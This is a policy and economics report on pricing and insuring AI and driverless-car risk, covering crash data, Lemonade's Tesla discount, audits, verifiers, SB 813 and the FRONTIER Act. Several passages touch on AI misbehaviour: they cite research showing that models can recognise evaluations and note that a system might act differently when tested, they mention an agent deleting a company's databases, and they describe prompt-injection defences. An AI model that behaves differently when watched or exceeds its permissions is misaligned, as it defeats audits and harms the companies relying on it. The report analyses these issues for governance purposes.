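The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, published an independent check in July 2026. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared federal reports of driverless crashes with police records of crashes involving human drivers. The federal reports had to be filtered first, because until a rule change in 2025 companies had to report minor scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers discarded about a quarter of the reports, then judged that a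 typical driver would have reported only 22 percent of the remaining 736 crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these reportable crashes over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

The study counts crashes regardless of who caused them, so it doesn't directly test the claims figures, but its results are in the same direction. Waymo has since released its own crash figures for a much longer distance, which Clubic describes in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

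| Comparison with human drivers | Driverless miles | What it counts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo and Swiss Re, 2024 | 25.3 million | Liability claims for injury | 92% |
| IIHS, July 2026 | About 50 million | Crashes with injuries | 81% |
| Waymo, September 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with injuries | 82% |

Waymo's newest figure depends on choices the company made, including a 32 percent correction for unreported injury crashes. Its taxis also often drive between fares with nobody inside to be injured. But the IIHS result is similar, so these choices are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

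An insurer still couldn't apply one discount everywhere. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent below it in San Francisco and 4 percent above it in Austin, where the company had driven relatively little. If an insurer gave a San Francisco fleet a 68 percent discount based on the overall result, it would collect $32 for every $65 of expected losses.

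When local data is thin, actuaries blend it with a wider record and call the weight on the local data its credibility. An insurer that gave Austin's figures a weight of 20 percent and the overall result 80 percent would expect losses of 0.2 × 104 + 0.8 × 32, or about 46 percent of the human level. It would raise the weight on Austin as the miles added up. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this approach to automated cars that move into new conditions. A deployer that moves a chatbot from fare questions to medical advice creates much the same problem.

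### Half price for Tesla's system

The discount available to ordinary drivers is for a different technology from Waymo's. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would cut its price per mile by about 50 percent whenever Tesla's Full Self-Driving system was on. Despite the name, a person has to supervise the system, which Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) describes as driver assistance. IIHS warns that supervising such systems is monotonous and that many drivers trust them too much. Insurers can therefore infer very little about Tesla's record from Waymo's.

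The discount also applies to only part of the bill. NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* explains that customers on these policies pay a monthly base rate plus a few cents per mile. For example, with a base rate of $60 and a price of 6 cents a mile, someone who drives 1,000 miles a month pays $120. If Tesla's system drives 800 of those miles at half the per-mile price, the bill falls 20 percent, to $96.

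Lemonade knows far more about the risks it insures than cyber insurers learned from their questionnaires. With the customer's permission, it connects to the car through Tesla's data service, which separates the miles the system drove from the miles the person drove. Its pricing models also use the software version and the precision of the car's sensors. Lemonade doesn't have to rely on customers to report their software version or how often the system is on.

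The evidence for the 50 percent figure is less clear. Lemonade cited "what the data shows" in its announcement without publishing the data, and InsideEVs noted that outsiders could not tell what the company was relying on.

Even if Lemonade's customers have half as many claims per mile with the system on, the system may not be the reason. Suppose customers use the system on highways and drive themselves in town, and highways have half as many crashes per mile whoever is driving. Lemonade would then see half as many claims per mile with the system on, even if the system made no difference. Its price would be right until the discount persuaded customers to use the system in town, where it wouldn't reduce claims. The system would also look safer than it is if people took over just before a crash and the insurer counted those crashes as manual driving.

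Electrek notes that Tesla's own insurance arm offers a discount of up to 10 percent for using the system. Tesla presumably knows at least as much about its cars as Lemonade does, so its smaller discount is a reason for caution about Lemonade's larger one. But the two discounts may apply to different parts of the bill, and Lemonade's was effectively worth 20 percent in the example above. Lemonade is also trying to win Tesla owners as customers, which gives it a reason to charge less even if the evidence is limited.

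Lemonade has since extended the offer to Colorado (Recamara, 2026, *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*) and was still charging half price in September (Phillips, 2026, *Why One Insurer Is Charging Half Price for Every Mile*). Its losses evidently haven't been bad enough to make it stop, but it doesn't seem to have published any claims results, and it may not know much yet either. At the human rate in the larger Swiss Re comparison, 10 million miles would produce about 31 property claims. If Lemonade counted 15, the true reduction in claims could plausibly be anything from 20 to 73 percent.

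Other insurers want more evidence before they follow. NAMIC, an American association of mutual insurers, says insurers need credible data on how often automated cars crash, how severe the crashes are, what causes them, and what repairs cost (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). Repair costs could matter a lot, because minor collisions can damage a driverless car's expensive sensors. If a fleet had 68 percent fewer crashes but each one cost twice as much to repair, its repair bill would fall by only 36 percent. A jury might also expect more from a car that can see in every direction, which would raise the cost of each injury claim.

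Lemonade's offer is still the kind of published discount that insurers selling AI liability policies haven't provided. It gives drivers a small reason to use the system. The customer above saves $24 a month, while a subscription to the system costs $99 a month, according to InsideEVs. Tesla gains only indirectly, if cheaper insurance attracts buyers. Shai Wininger, Lemonade's president, promised that prices would drop further as the software became safer. If a new version halved the per-mile price again, this customer would save another $12 a month, which would give Tesla a weak financial reason to build it. Tesla would have a much stronger reason if it had to pay for the crashes.

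### The insurer pays first

A driver using a driver-assistance system is still responsible for the driving, so their insurer will usually pay for a crash they cause. If nobody is driving, the victim may have to prove that a company's software was defective. In the United States, a robotaxi case is unlikely to fit a single theory of liability, according to Advocate Magazine's *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, written for lawyers who bring such claims. But Waymo develops the system and runs the service, so a successful claim against it at least reaches the company that can fix the fault.

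Privately owned cars separate the two roles, and the United Kingdom passed the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act for them in 2018. It covers cars that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely, which presumably excludes systems that need constant supervision. Under the part headed *Automated vehicles*, if such a car causes an accident while driving itself, "the insurer is liable for that damage". The victim doesn't have to show that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The person in the driver's seat can claim too, unless the accident was wholly due to their own negligence in letting the car drive itself. If the car has no insurance, its owner is liable (HSF Kramer, 2018).

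The insurer can then claim its money back from whoever was responsible, including the makers of the vehicle and its software, according to Clyde & Co's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 completes journey and receives Royal Assent* (2018). This second step is the one that could change how the vehicle and software are engineered.

Suppose a fault in one model's braking software causes 1,000 crashes a year, with losses of £5,000 each. No victim would hire software experts to recover £5,000. The insurers pay out £5 million and have records of all the crashes, so they can afford to investigate and can show a pattern. If they recover the £5 million from the maker, and the fault costs £1 million to fix, the maker will fix it. If they recover nothing, they can still charge more to insure that model. Spread over 100,000 cars, the extra cost is £50 a year for each owner, and few people would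 choose a different car to save that.

So the strength of the signal depends on how often insurers recover their money from makers, and the Act doesn't make this easy. Insurers have to rely on existing negligence and product liability law, so they face the problems of proof that the Act spares the victim. A maker with better access to the car's records could win many of these disputes, and owners would then pay for its mistakes through their premiums. But the insurer's claim depends on what the maker would have owed the victim. This should make it harder for the maker to limit the claim by contract, whereas the airline in the earlier example could recover no more than a year's fees from its AI developer.

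Owners keep some responsibility. Freeths' *Automated & Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (2018) explains that the insurer can limit or exclude its liability if the insured person altered the software or failed to install a safety-critical update, and can recover some of its costs. Chubb's cyber insurance has a similar "neglected software" term. The maker has to provide the update and the owner only has to install it, which is a sensible division of work.

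### Where else could claims set the price?

Driving suits this kind of pricing because similar accidents happen often, insurers can count them against a common measure of use, and there is a long record of how people perform the same task. But the data are still incomplete. American law makes companies report automated crashes but not the miles they drive, and Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The IIHS researchers attributed 50 police-reportable crashes to Cruise, a former rival. Cruise's record would match Waymo's if it had driven 40 million miles but would be worse than the average person's if it had driven 10 million, and outsiders can't tell which figure is closer.

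Reading invoices nearly meets all three conditions. There are thousands of similar documents, someone can check the answers, and a company can count the errors its clerks make. This is probably why Munich Re can already insure a model's accuracy.

Customer service could meet them too, with some effort. An airline's fare experts could mark 1,000 answers from its chatbot and 1,000 from its staff without knowing which were which. If the staff got 30 wrong and the chatbot 15, an insurer would have the chatbot's error rate and a human baseline. The insurer would need these checks as well as the claims, because passengers often don't notice a wrong answer. To compare airlines, it would also need them to mark answers in the same way.

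Legal filings have the same problem as robotaxis, because nobody knows how many are written with AI. Courts could get this number by asking lawyers to declare when they used AI, though careless lawyers might not do so.

Errors in AI-written medical notes are harder to price. There is a long record of malpractice claims against doctors, but an error in a note may not hurt anyone for years, and by then the clinic has probably replaced the model. The doctor who signed the note also shares the blame. An insurer would struggle to learn from such claims in time to adjust its premiums.

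The risk from general-purpose agents looks even harder to measure. Their mistakes can be harmless or can delete a company's databases, as happened at PocketOS, so the number of errors is a poor guide to the size of the losses. There is no obvious equivalent of a mile, since a task can take one step or a thousand. There is also no reliable figure for how often people delete databases by accident to compare with agents.

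Even in driving, there is too little data to measure the rarest losses. Clubic notes that after 271 million miles, Waymo still hasn't driven enough to report fatal crashes separately.

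## Can verified technical controls replace financial exposure?

The argument for skin in the game depends on outsiders being unable to see how careful someone is. In Taleb and Sandis's example, a builder can save money on the foundations because nobody will look there, so only the fear of punishment keeps him careful. People who favour verified controls accept this but argue that if outsiders can inspect the foundations, that fear is no longer needed.

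A verified control is a safeguard that an outsider has checked. The strongest claim for these controls is that they work better than financial exposure. A penalty influences a company only if its managers understand the risk, expect to pay and have the money. But a payment system that refuses any refund above $5,000 without an employee's approval works no matter who runs the company or how much they stand to lose.

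### How much exposure can an audit replace?

In the earlier example, a deployer could spend $300,000 a year on safety work and cut the annual chance of a $10 million accident from 10 percent to 4 percent, reducing expected losses by $600,000 a year. With a flat premium, the work would pay for itself only if the deployer kept at least half of each loss.

Suppose the insurer now sends an auditor every year, who catches missing safety work with probability *q*. When the auditor finds it missing, the insurer adds a surcharge equal to the extra claims it expects to pay as a result. If the deployer keeps a share *c* of each loss as co-insurance, the insurer pays the remaining 1 − *c*, so the surcharge is (1 − *c*) × $600,000.

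Skipping the work then costs the deployer *c* × $600,000 a year in extra losses of its own, plus an average of *q* × (1 − *c*) × $600,000 in surcharges. It does the work if these add up to at least $300,000. Dividing everything by $600,000 gives the condition:

*c* + *q*(1 − *c*) ≥ 0.5

The left side is the share of the extra risk that the deployer bears, through its own losses or the surcharge. Solving for *c* gives the smallest share it must keep, (0.5 − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

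| Chance that the auditor catches missing work | Smallest share the deployer must keep | Its part of a $10 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | $5 million |
| 10% | 44.4% | $4.4 million |
| 20% | 37.5% | $3.75 million |
| 40% | 16.7% | $1.7 million |
| 50% or more | None | $0 |

In this model, verification can replace co-insurance, as its supporters claim, even if the auditor has only a one-in-two chance of catching the missing work. If the chance is one in five, the deployer must still keep 37.5 percent of each loss, which is more than many companies would accept.

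The threshold in the formula is 0.5 because the work costs half of what it saves. If the work cost $60,000, the threshold would be 0.1, and an auditor who caught one case in ten would be enough. If it cost $500,000, the threshold would be 0.83, and even with a 50% chance of being caught, the deployer would have to keep two-thirds of each loss. Audits therefore replace exposure most easily for cheap precautions, which companies have the least reason to skip.

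The model assumes that the deployer is strictly liable, can pay its share and cares only about average cost. It also assumes that the insurer calculates the right surcharge and actually charges it. If a deployer that fails the audit can instead avoid the surcharge by starting the work, failing costs it only the $300,000 it would have spent anyway, and if the auditor misses the problem it saves the money. It therefore loses nothing by waiting for the audit. Unless the auditor is certain to catch the problem, the deployer again needs to keep 50 percent of each loss before it will do the work unprompted. The audit still gets companies that fail it to do the work, but it doesn't encourage anyone to do the work beforehand.

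If the auditor also wrongly fails careful deployers with probability *f*, how much the audit encourages care depends on the difference between *q* and *f*. An auditor who catches half of the careless deployers but wrongly fails a tenth of the careful ones gives deployers no more reason to be careful than one who catches 40 percent and never fails a careful one, so the deployer has to keep 16.7 percent.

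The most doubtful assumption is that the auditor is equally likely to notice any missing precaution. Suppose a $100,000 filter cuts the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 8 percent, and $200,000 of careful review by staff cuts it from 8 percent to 4 percent. The auditor always notices a missing filter and never notices careless review. The deployer will install the filter even if it is fully insured. But the review costs $200,000 and saves $400,000 a year in expected losses, so the deployer will pay for the review only if it bears at least half of each loss. Checking the filter doesn't lower that share.

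Verification has one clear advantage over co-insurance. Co-insurance can't persuade the earlier company, which has only $4 million, to do the safety work, but a surcharge for skipping the work could, because it is due before any accident happens. If the law required this company to buy full cover, and an auditor had at least a one-in-two chance of catching missing work, the company would do the work as long as it had the cash to pay its premiums.

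### Limits on what a system can do

How far verification can replace financial exposure depends on which safeguards an outsider can check. Hard limits on permissions or spending are among the easiest to check. An auditor can read the rule that blocks refunds above $5,000, try a refund of $5,001 and confirm that it fails. The failed refund proves that the system can't make that payment through that route. Because the limit sits outside the AI model, it still applies after the company replaces the model, as long as nobody changes the limit or gives the system another way to pay.

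A $5,000 limit on each refund doesn't prevent losses from smaller refunds. A chatbot that wrongly grants 1,000 refunds of $800 costs the airline $800,000, so the airline would also need a cap on the daily total. No limit on payments stops a chatbot from giving a passenger wrong information about a fare.

Researchers have tried to extend hard limits to agents that read emails and documents, which may contain hidden instructions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a plan before it reads any outside text. A separate program then checks each action against rules about where the data came from and where it may go. In a test on simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. An auditor could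 check the rules without understanding the AI model, but somebody has to write them, and the guarantee covers only the actions they describe. The company also has a reason to loosen the rules after the auditor leaves, because the protected agent completes fewer tasks.

### Logs that show tampering

A company can keep a log of what its AI system does that reveals later changes. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry changes every code that follows. An outsider who holds a copy of the latest code can detect any later change to the entries it covers. That doesn't prove the system recorded everything, or that anyone at the company read the log and acted on it.

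Logs help most after an accident. Suppose the deployer has full cover under a policy that pays only if it did the safety work, and the insurer checks the logs after an accident. A deployer that skips the work has a 10 percent chance of a $10 million accident, so its expected cost is $1 million multiplied by the chance that the insurer catches it. Since the work costs $300,000, a 30 percent chance of being caught is enough, compared with 50 percent under the yearly audit. The insurer also saves money because it investigates only after accidents. But like any threat to refuse a claim, this one does little to deter a company that couldn't pay for the accident itself.

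### Test results and certificates

An auditor can also run a sample of test cases and count the failures. If the cases resemble real use, the count gives a fair estimate of how often the system makes common errors, such as wrong answers about fares. But like AIUC's 5,000 simulations, it gives little information about rare errors. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million at the same 95 percent confidence would take about three million tests in a row without a failure.

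The result also applies only to the version that the auditor tested and to situations like those in the sample. A system may behave differently if it can tell that it's being tested. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave AI models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. When the best model compared a random test with a random real case, it rated the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. The study doesn't show that the models behaved better when they recognised a test, but it does mean that an auditor can't assume that a system behaves the same way in tests and in real use, particularly since newer models may be better at telling them apart.

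Organisational certificates, such as AIUC-1, cover how a company manages its AI systems and sometimes include tests of the systems themselves. An auditor reads policies, interviews staff and checks who has authority to stop a release. A pass shows that the procedures existed during the audit period, and perhaps that people followed them, but not that they prevent accidents.

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, treats whether a developer follows its safety framework and whether that framework is good enough as separate questions. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), it would require every large developer to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that it follows the framework. A developer could pass this audit with a weak framework, so the bill would also require the very largest developers to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework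 and safeguards are good enough. That judgment is much harder to get right than the audit.

### Harms that nobody listed

An auditor can check only for problems that somebody has thought of. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis written for California legislators, describes Twitter's tool for cropping photos, which was meant to centre them on faces or other interesting details. Users noticed that it favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men, and Twitter later confirmed this. A test of whether the tool found faces could have missed the problem.

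A company can be liable for a harm even if no checklist included it, so liability gives the company a reason to look for new problems and to fix them as soon as users notice them. This is the best argument for keeping some exposure even where audits are good. But a company can't prevent a harm it has no way of foreseeing, and under a negligence rule it usually owes nothing for one. Many other harms, including biased cropping, may never lead to a successful claim. Exposure matters most for harms that the company could discover with some effort but that an outsider wouldn't know to look for.

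### Who checks the checker?

Verification also moves the problem of hidden care from the company to the auditor, who may or may not check carefully. Several proposals rely on an *independent verification organisation*, a private body that the government licenses to certify AI developers against safety goals. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, developed the underlying idea of "regulatory markets", in which companies must buy oversight from competing private regulators. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the White House on AI, proposed his own version, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

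Weil objects that the developer usually chooses and pays the verifier. A verifier that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can shop around for a lenient one. Supporters reply that the government can withdraw a lax verifier's licence. Weil answers that this would require officials who can second-guess technical judgments and resist powerful companies, and that a government with such officials would have much less need for private verifiers.

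He thinks an insurer is a better judge because it pays when it is wrong. It can hire the same specialists as a verifier or contract the testing out to an independent firm, which answers to a client that loses money if the assessment is mistaken. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers are solvent and follow ordinary rules of conduct. An insurer can also charge more when it can't tell how dangerous a system is, so a developer could lower its premium by making its systems easier to evaluate.

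Supporters of verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers now pay to test their products. Weil replies that this arrangement works because a toaster's buyers are the people it might burn, so they want strict tests, whereas much of the risk from frontier AI falls on third parties.

The deployer in the earlier example shows how much the incentives of a verifier and an insurer can differ. Suppose a verifier makes $50,000 a year from certifying the deployer and will lose the client if it insists on the safety work. Certifying the deployer without the work raises the chance of an accident by six percentage points. If the government withdraws the verifier's licence after one such accident in five, and the licence is worth $2 million, leniency costs the verifier an average of $24,000 a year. That is less than the $50,000 it would lose by insisting, so it certifies the deployer.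 An insurer that covered the deployer without the work would collect a $400,000 premium and pay an average of $1 million a year in claims, so it would rather lose the client.

But this result depends on how the government responds. If it withdrew the licence after every such accident, leniency would cost the verifier $120,000 a year, so the verifier would refuse the certificate. Weil and his opponents therefore disagree partly about how reliably the government would punish lax verifiers. Weil has good reason to doubt that it would, since accidents may be rare and officials may find it hard to show that the verifier was careless. But judging one verifier's work after an accident is easier than judging every AI system beforehand.

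Ball's proposal usefully gives developers a reason to avoid verifiers with a reputation for leniency. If the government withdrew a verifier's licence, every developer that the verifier had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits. This could work well if developers expected the government to withdraw licences. But the more developers a verifier certified, the more disruptive it would be to withdraw its licence, so officials might hesitate to punish the largest verifier.

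Fathom argues more generally that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, and that competing verifiers could improve their methods while remaining "accountable for real-world outcomes". Its co-founder Andrew Freedman made this case when he praised the FRONTIER Act. Fathom has an interest in the matter because it hoped to become a certifier itself, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a California bill that Fathom sponsored.

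The FRONTIER Act would make verifiers accountable to officials. A verifier would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. A department official could order another assessment to check the verifier's findings, and the verifier would have to report within seven days if an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress each year on how independent the verifiers were. Policy Gradients defends this division of work, in which specialists make the technical judgments and the department sets the licensing criteria and steps in when a catastrophe may be imminent.

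Yet the bill would also protect verifiers from almost any financial consequence. If a licensed verifier approved a developer's safeguards and a catastrophe followed, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that met its legal obligations could not be found guilty of wilful misconduct. If a verifier's careless approval led to $1 billion of property damage, it would owe no damages. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, leaves out this immunity.

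Without the immunity, few firms would agree to assess a frontier model, because one mistake could expose them to billions of dollars in claims. But a verifier could bear limited liability, such as several years of its fees, without facing ruin. As written, the bill closely matches what Weil criticizes.

Weil partly concedes the best answer to his argument. The bill's verifiers would assess catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion of property damage. Weil accepts that in an extreme catastrophe an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, because it couldn't pay the claims. The advantage of insurance over the verifier model is therefore greatest for losses that insurers can cover. For those, he suggests a fairly small change, amending the FRONTIER Act to link verification to compulsory insurance.

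### Less liability in exchange for verification

Some proposals go further and reward verification with protection from lawsuits. In Ball's 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a developer could choose to be certified by a licensed private body that audits it about once a year. In return, nobody could sue it for harm caused by customers who misuse its models. Ball compares the developer to a telephone company, which isn't liable when someone uses a phone to commit fraud.

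The protection wouldn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also wouldn't cover harm to outsiders from a model that escapes the developer's own testing, so a developer in OpenAI's position after the Hugging Face breach could still be sued. Ball also suggests that lawmakers could weaken or remove the protection above a certain amount of damage, such as $500 million.

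A liability shield works much like free insurance for the company, except that victims don't get paid. Suppose the deployer in the earlier example must install the $100,000 filter to be certified, but doesn't have to do the careful review because the certifier can't check it. With a full shield, the deployer installs the filter, skips the review and owes nothing for accidents. The chance of an accident is 8 percent, and victims bear an average of $800,000 a year. Without the shield, a solvent uninsured deployer does both, the chance falls to 4 percent, and victims are compensated. Weil's other criticism of the idea is that a shield rewards only what earns the certificate, while liability rewards any worthwhile way of reducing risk.

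### What happened to California's SB 813

California considered a shield much broader than Ball's. The first version of SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, gave a full defence against claims for injury or property damage if a private certifier had approved the AI system. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it protected developers, deployers and users even if they were negligent, and excluded only intentional misconduct. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified driving system and puts it on public roads anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The bill would also have given deployers a reason not to investigate certified systems, since what they didn't know couldn't be used to show that they acted on purpose.

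The committee expected competing certifiers to lower their standards to attract clients. In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer of a certified system had taken care until the victim produced evidence otherwise. This protection was much weaker and covered only developers.

The legislative record shows that SB 813 became law in 2026, although Weil wrote on 29 July that it had failed in that year's session. A Senate committee did hold back the version with the presumption on 23 May 2025, according to Plural Policy. But McNerney rewrote the bill, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no presumption among the provisions of the January 2026 version. The Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7, and an Assembly committee was considering it on 1 July. The Senate accepted the Assembly's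 changes on 30 August by 37 votes to none. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September as chapter 179 of the year's laws. CIO Dive also reported the signing, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) confirms the date. Weil was right, however, that California had not adopted the shield.

The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating verifiers, and it doesn't require developers to hire one. A verifier may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. This stops a developer from buying a pass directly, though the developer can still switch verifiers the following year. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone audited the system is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

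Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. California may have few auditors to register at first. Trade groups that opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. These groups had an interest in avoiding audits, but their complaint that the audits had no agreed standards seems fair. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the new system as voluntary and flexible in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

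### Connecticut and the FRONTIER Act

Connecticut's broad AI law, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in May 2026, includes a small pilot programme for independent verification. The pilot begins on 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI, an audit firm. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) written before the law passed. Weil says certification by these verifiers would help a company in court without shielding it completely. The state's main business association complained that the pilot offers no "true legal safe harbor" (CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*). By both accounts, a certified company could still lose a lawsuit, but it is unclear how much the certificate will help.

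The FRONTIER Act would require verification instead of rewarding it. The requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary lists no liability shield for developers and says the bill preserves laws of general application, which would ordinarily include negligence law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July 2026, and it was still there in September.

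| Design | Who must take part? | Effect of verification on liability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Nobody | Removes liability for customers' misuse, with exceptions | Proposed in 2025 |
| SB 813, first version | Nobody | Removes nearly all liability for injury and property damage | Replaced in 2025 |
| SB 813, second version | Nobody | Court presumes that the developer took care | Held in committee, May 2025 |
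| SB 813, as signed | Nobody | Court may take the audit into account | Law since September 2026 |
| Connecticut pilot | Nobody | Some help in court, no complete shield | Starts in July 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | The largest developers | No listed shield for developers, near-immunity for verifiers | In committee, September 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act's fines could replace the insurer's surcharge in the audit formula. Suppose a developer could save $50 million a year by neglecting its safeguards, and a verifier had a 20 percent chance of noticing. A fine would have to reach $250 million to remove the incentive. At $1 million a day, a single continuing violation would have to last 250 days. Such a fine is possible, but the bill punishes developers for refusing access, ignoring procedures or misleading officials, and doesn't list weak safeguards in themselves as a violation. Apart from a suspension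 order, the main pressure on a developer with weak safeguards would be a bad report that the government and the public could read.

### Using liability and regulation together

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) examines the more general choice between making companies pay for harm and making them meet safety standards in advance. Two considerations favour liability. Companies usually know more than regulators about the risks and costs of what they do, and liability is cheaper to run because courts get involved only after harm occurs. Two others favour regulation, because liability deters too little when a company can't pay for the harm it might do, or when it can expect to escape a lawsuit.

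Suppose a second deployer could buy the same $300,000 of safety work but would cause only $4 million of harm in an accident. The work would prevent only $240,000 of expected harm a year, so it isn't worth doing. A regulator that can't tell the two deployers apart must require the work from both or from neither. Requiring it from both wastes $60,000 a year at the second company. If both companies can pay for the harm they cause, no requirement is needed, because liability leads each one to the right decision. But if the first company has only $4 million, it skips the work without a requirement, and society loses $300,000 a year.

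Shavell concluded that regulation and liability often work best together. The regulator sets a minimum standard that suits most companies, and liability gives the more dangerous ones a reason to exceed it. In a second paper that year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, he showed that the minimum should be lower than it would be without liability, because liability also gives companies a reason to reduce risk.

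He also concluded that meeting the standard shouldn't automatically protect a company from liability, because then no company would have a reason to exceed it. Failing to meet it shouldn't automatically make a company liable either, because some companies pose less danger than the regulator assumed. The signed version of SB 813 follows both recommendations, since an audit doesn't decide the outcome of a lawsuit and a company isn't liable merely for ignoring the state's standards.

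Shavell's argument, however, assumes that the standard is compulsory. A company with $4 million that skips its safety work can also skip a voluntary audit, and it has little reason to want one because it already expects to avoid paying most of the damages. SB 813 therefore has the least effect on the companies that Shavell thought most needed regulation. The FRONTIER Act would compel verification, but only from developers with billions of dollars in revenue, so neither would require it of thinly funded deployers.

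## What can insurance do about losses no company can pay?

Under Shavell's theory, regulation is preferable to liability alone when a company can't pay for the harm it might do. With the largest AI developers, insurers may not be able to pay either. In the registration statement for its stock-market listing, which it made public on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

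The warning is weak evidence by itself. Companies fill IPO filings with everything that might go wrong, partly because investors can sue over risks they left out. Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. But insurers and brokers say much the same, even though they have a commercial interest in selling cover.

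### How much cover can a developer buy?

Insurers think the biggest AI companies could owe tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, but very little cover is on sale by comparison. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few of them to cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, and most to refuse much beyond $500 million.

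Insurers sell far more cover to other industries. Trout finds that the largest policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, provide a few billion dollars of cover, and that no company seems to have more than about $20 billion of cover in total. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, but it must also support their policies on homes, cars and factories.

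Kalinich worries more about a fault in a model that many companies share than about any single company's loss. Some AI policies also limit cover by excluding "black-box" systems that the buyer can't explain, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. This exclusion could rule out most frontier models, since Anthropic itself concedes that developers can't fully control what a model produces.

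### How OpenAI and Anthropic insure themselves

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That would pay 1 percent of a $30 billion liability. OpenAI had raised nearly $60 billion from investors and was also considering setting aside some of its own money for claims, known as self-insurance.

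One option it discussed was a *captive*, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek account of the same report, adds that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for risks such as cyberattacks.

If OpenAI put $1 billion into a captive (an insurer it owns) and the captive then paid a $1 billion claim, OpenAI's owners would be $1 billion poorer, the same as if OpenAI had paid the claim itself. A captive therefore keeps all of the company's skin in the game, which should please critics of insurance. It also sets aside money that might otherwise be spent on computing power. But no outsider with money at stake examines the company's safeguards, so a captive offers little of what supporters of AI insurance want.

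Anthropic paid part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with its own money because its insurance did not fully cover it, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Sellers also reports that the filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses with no upper limit.

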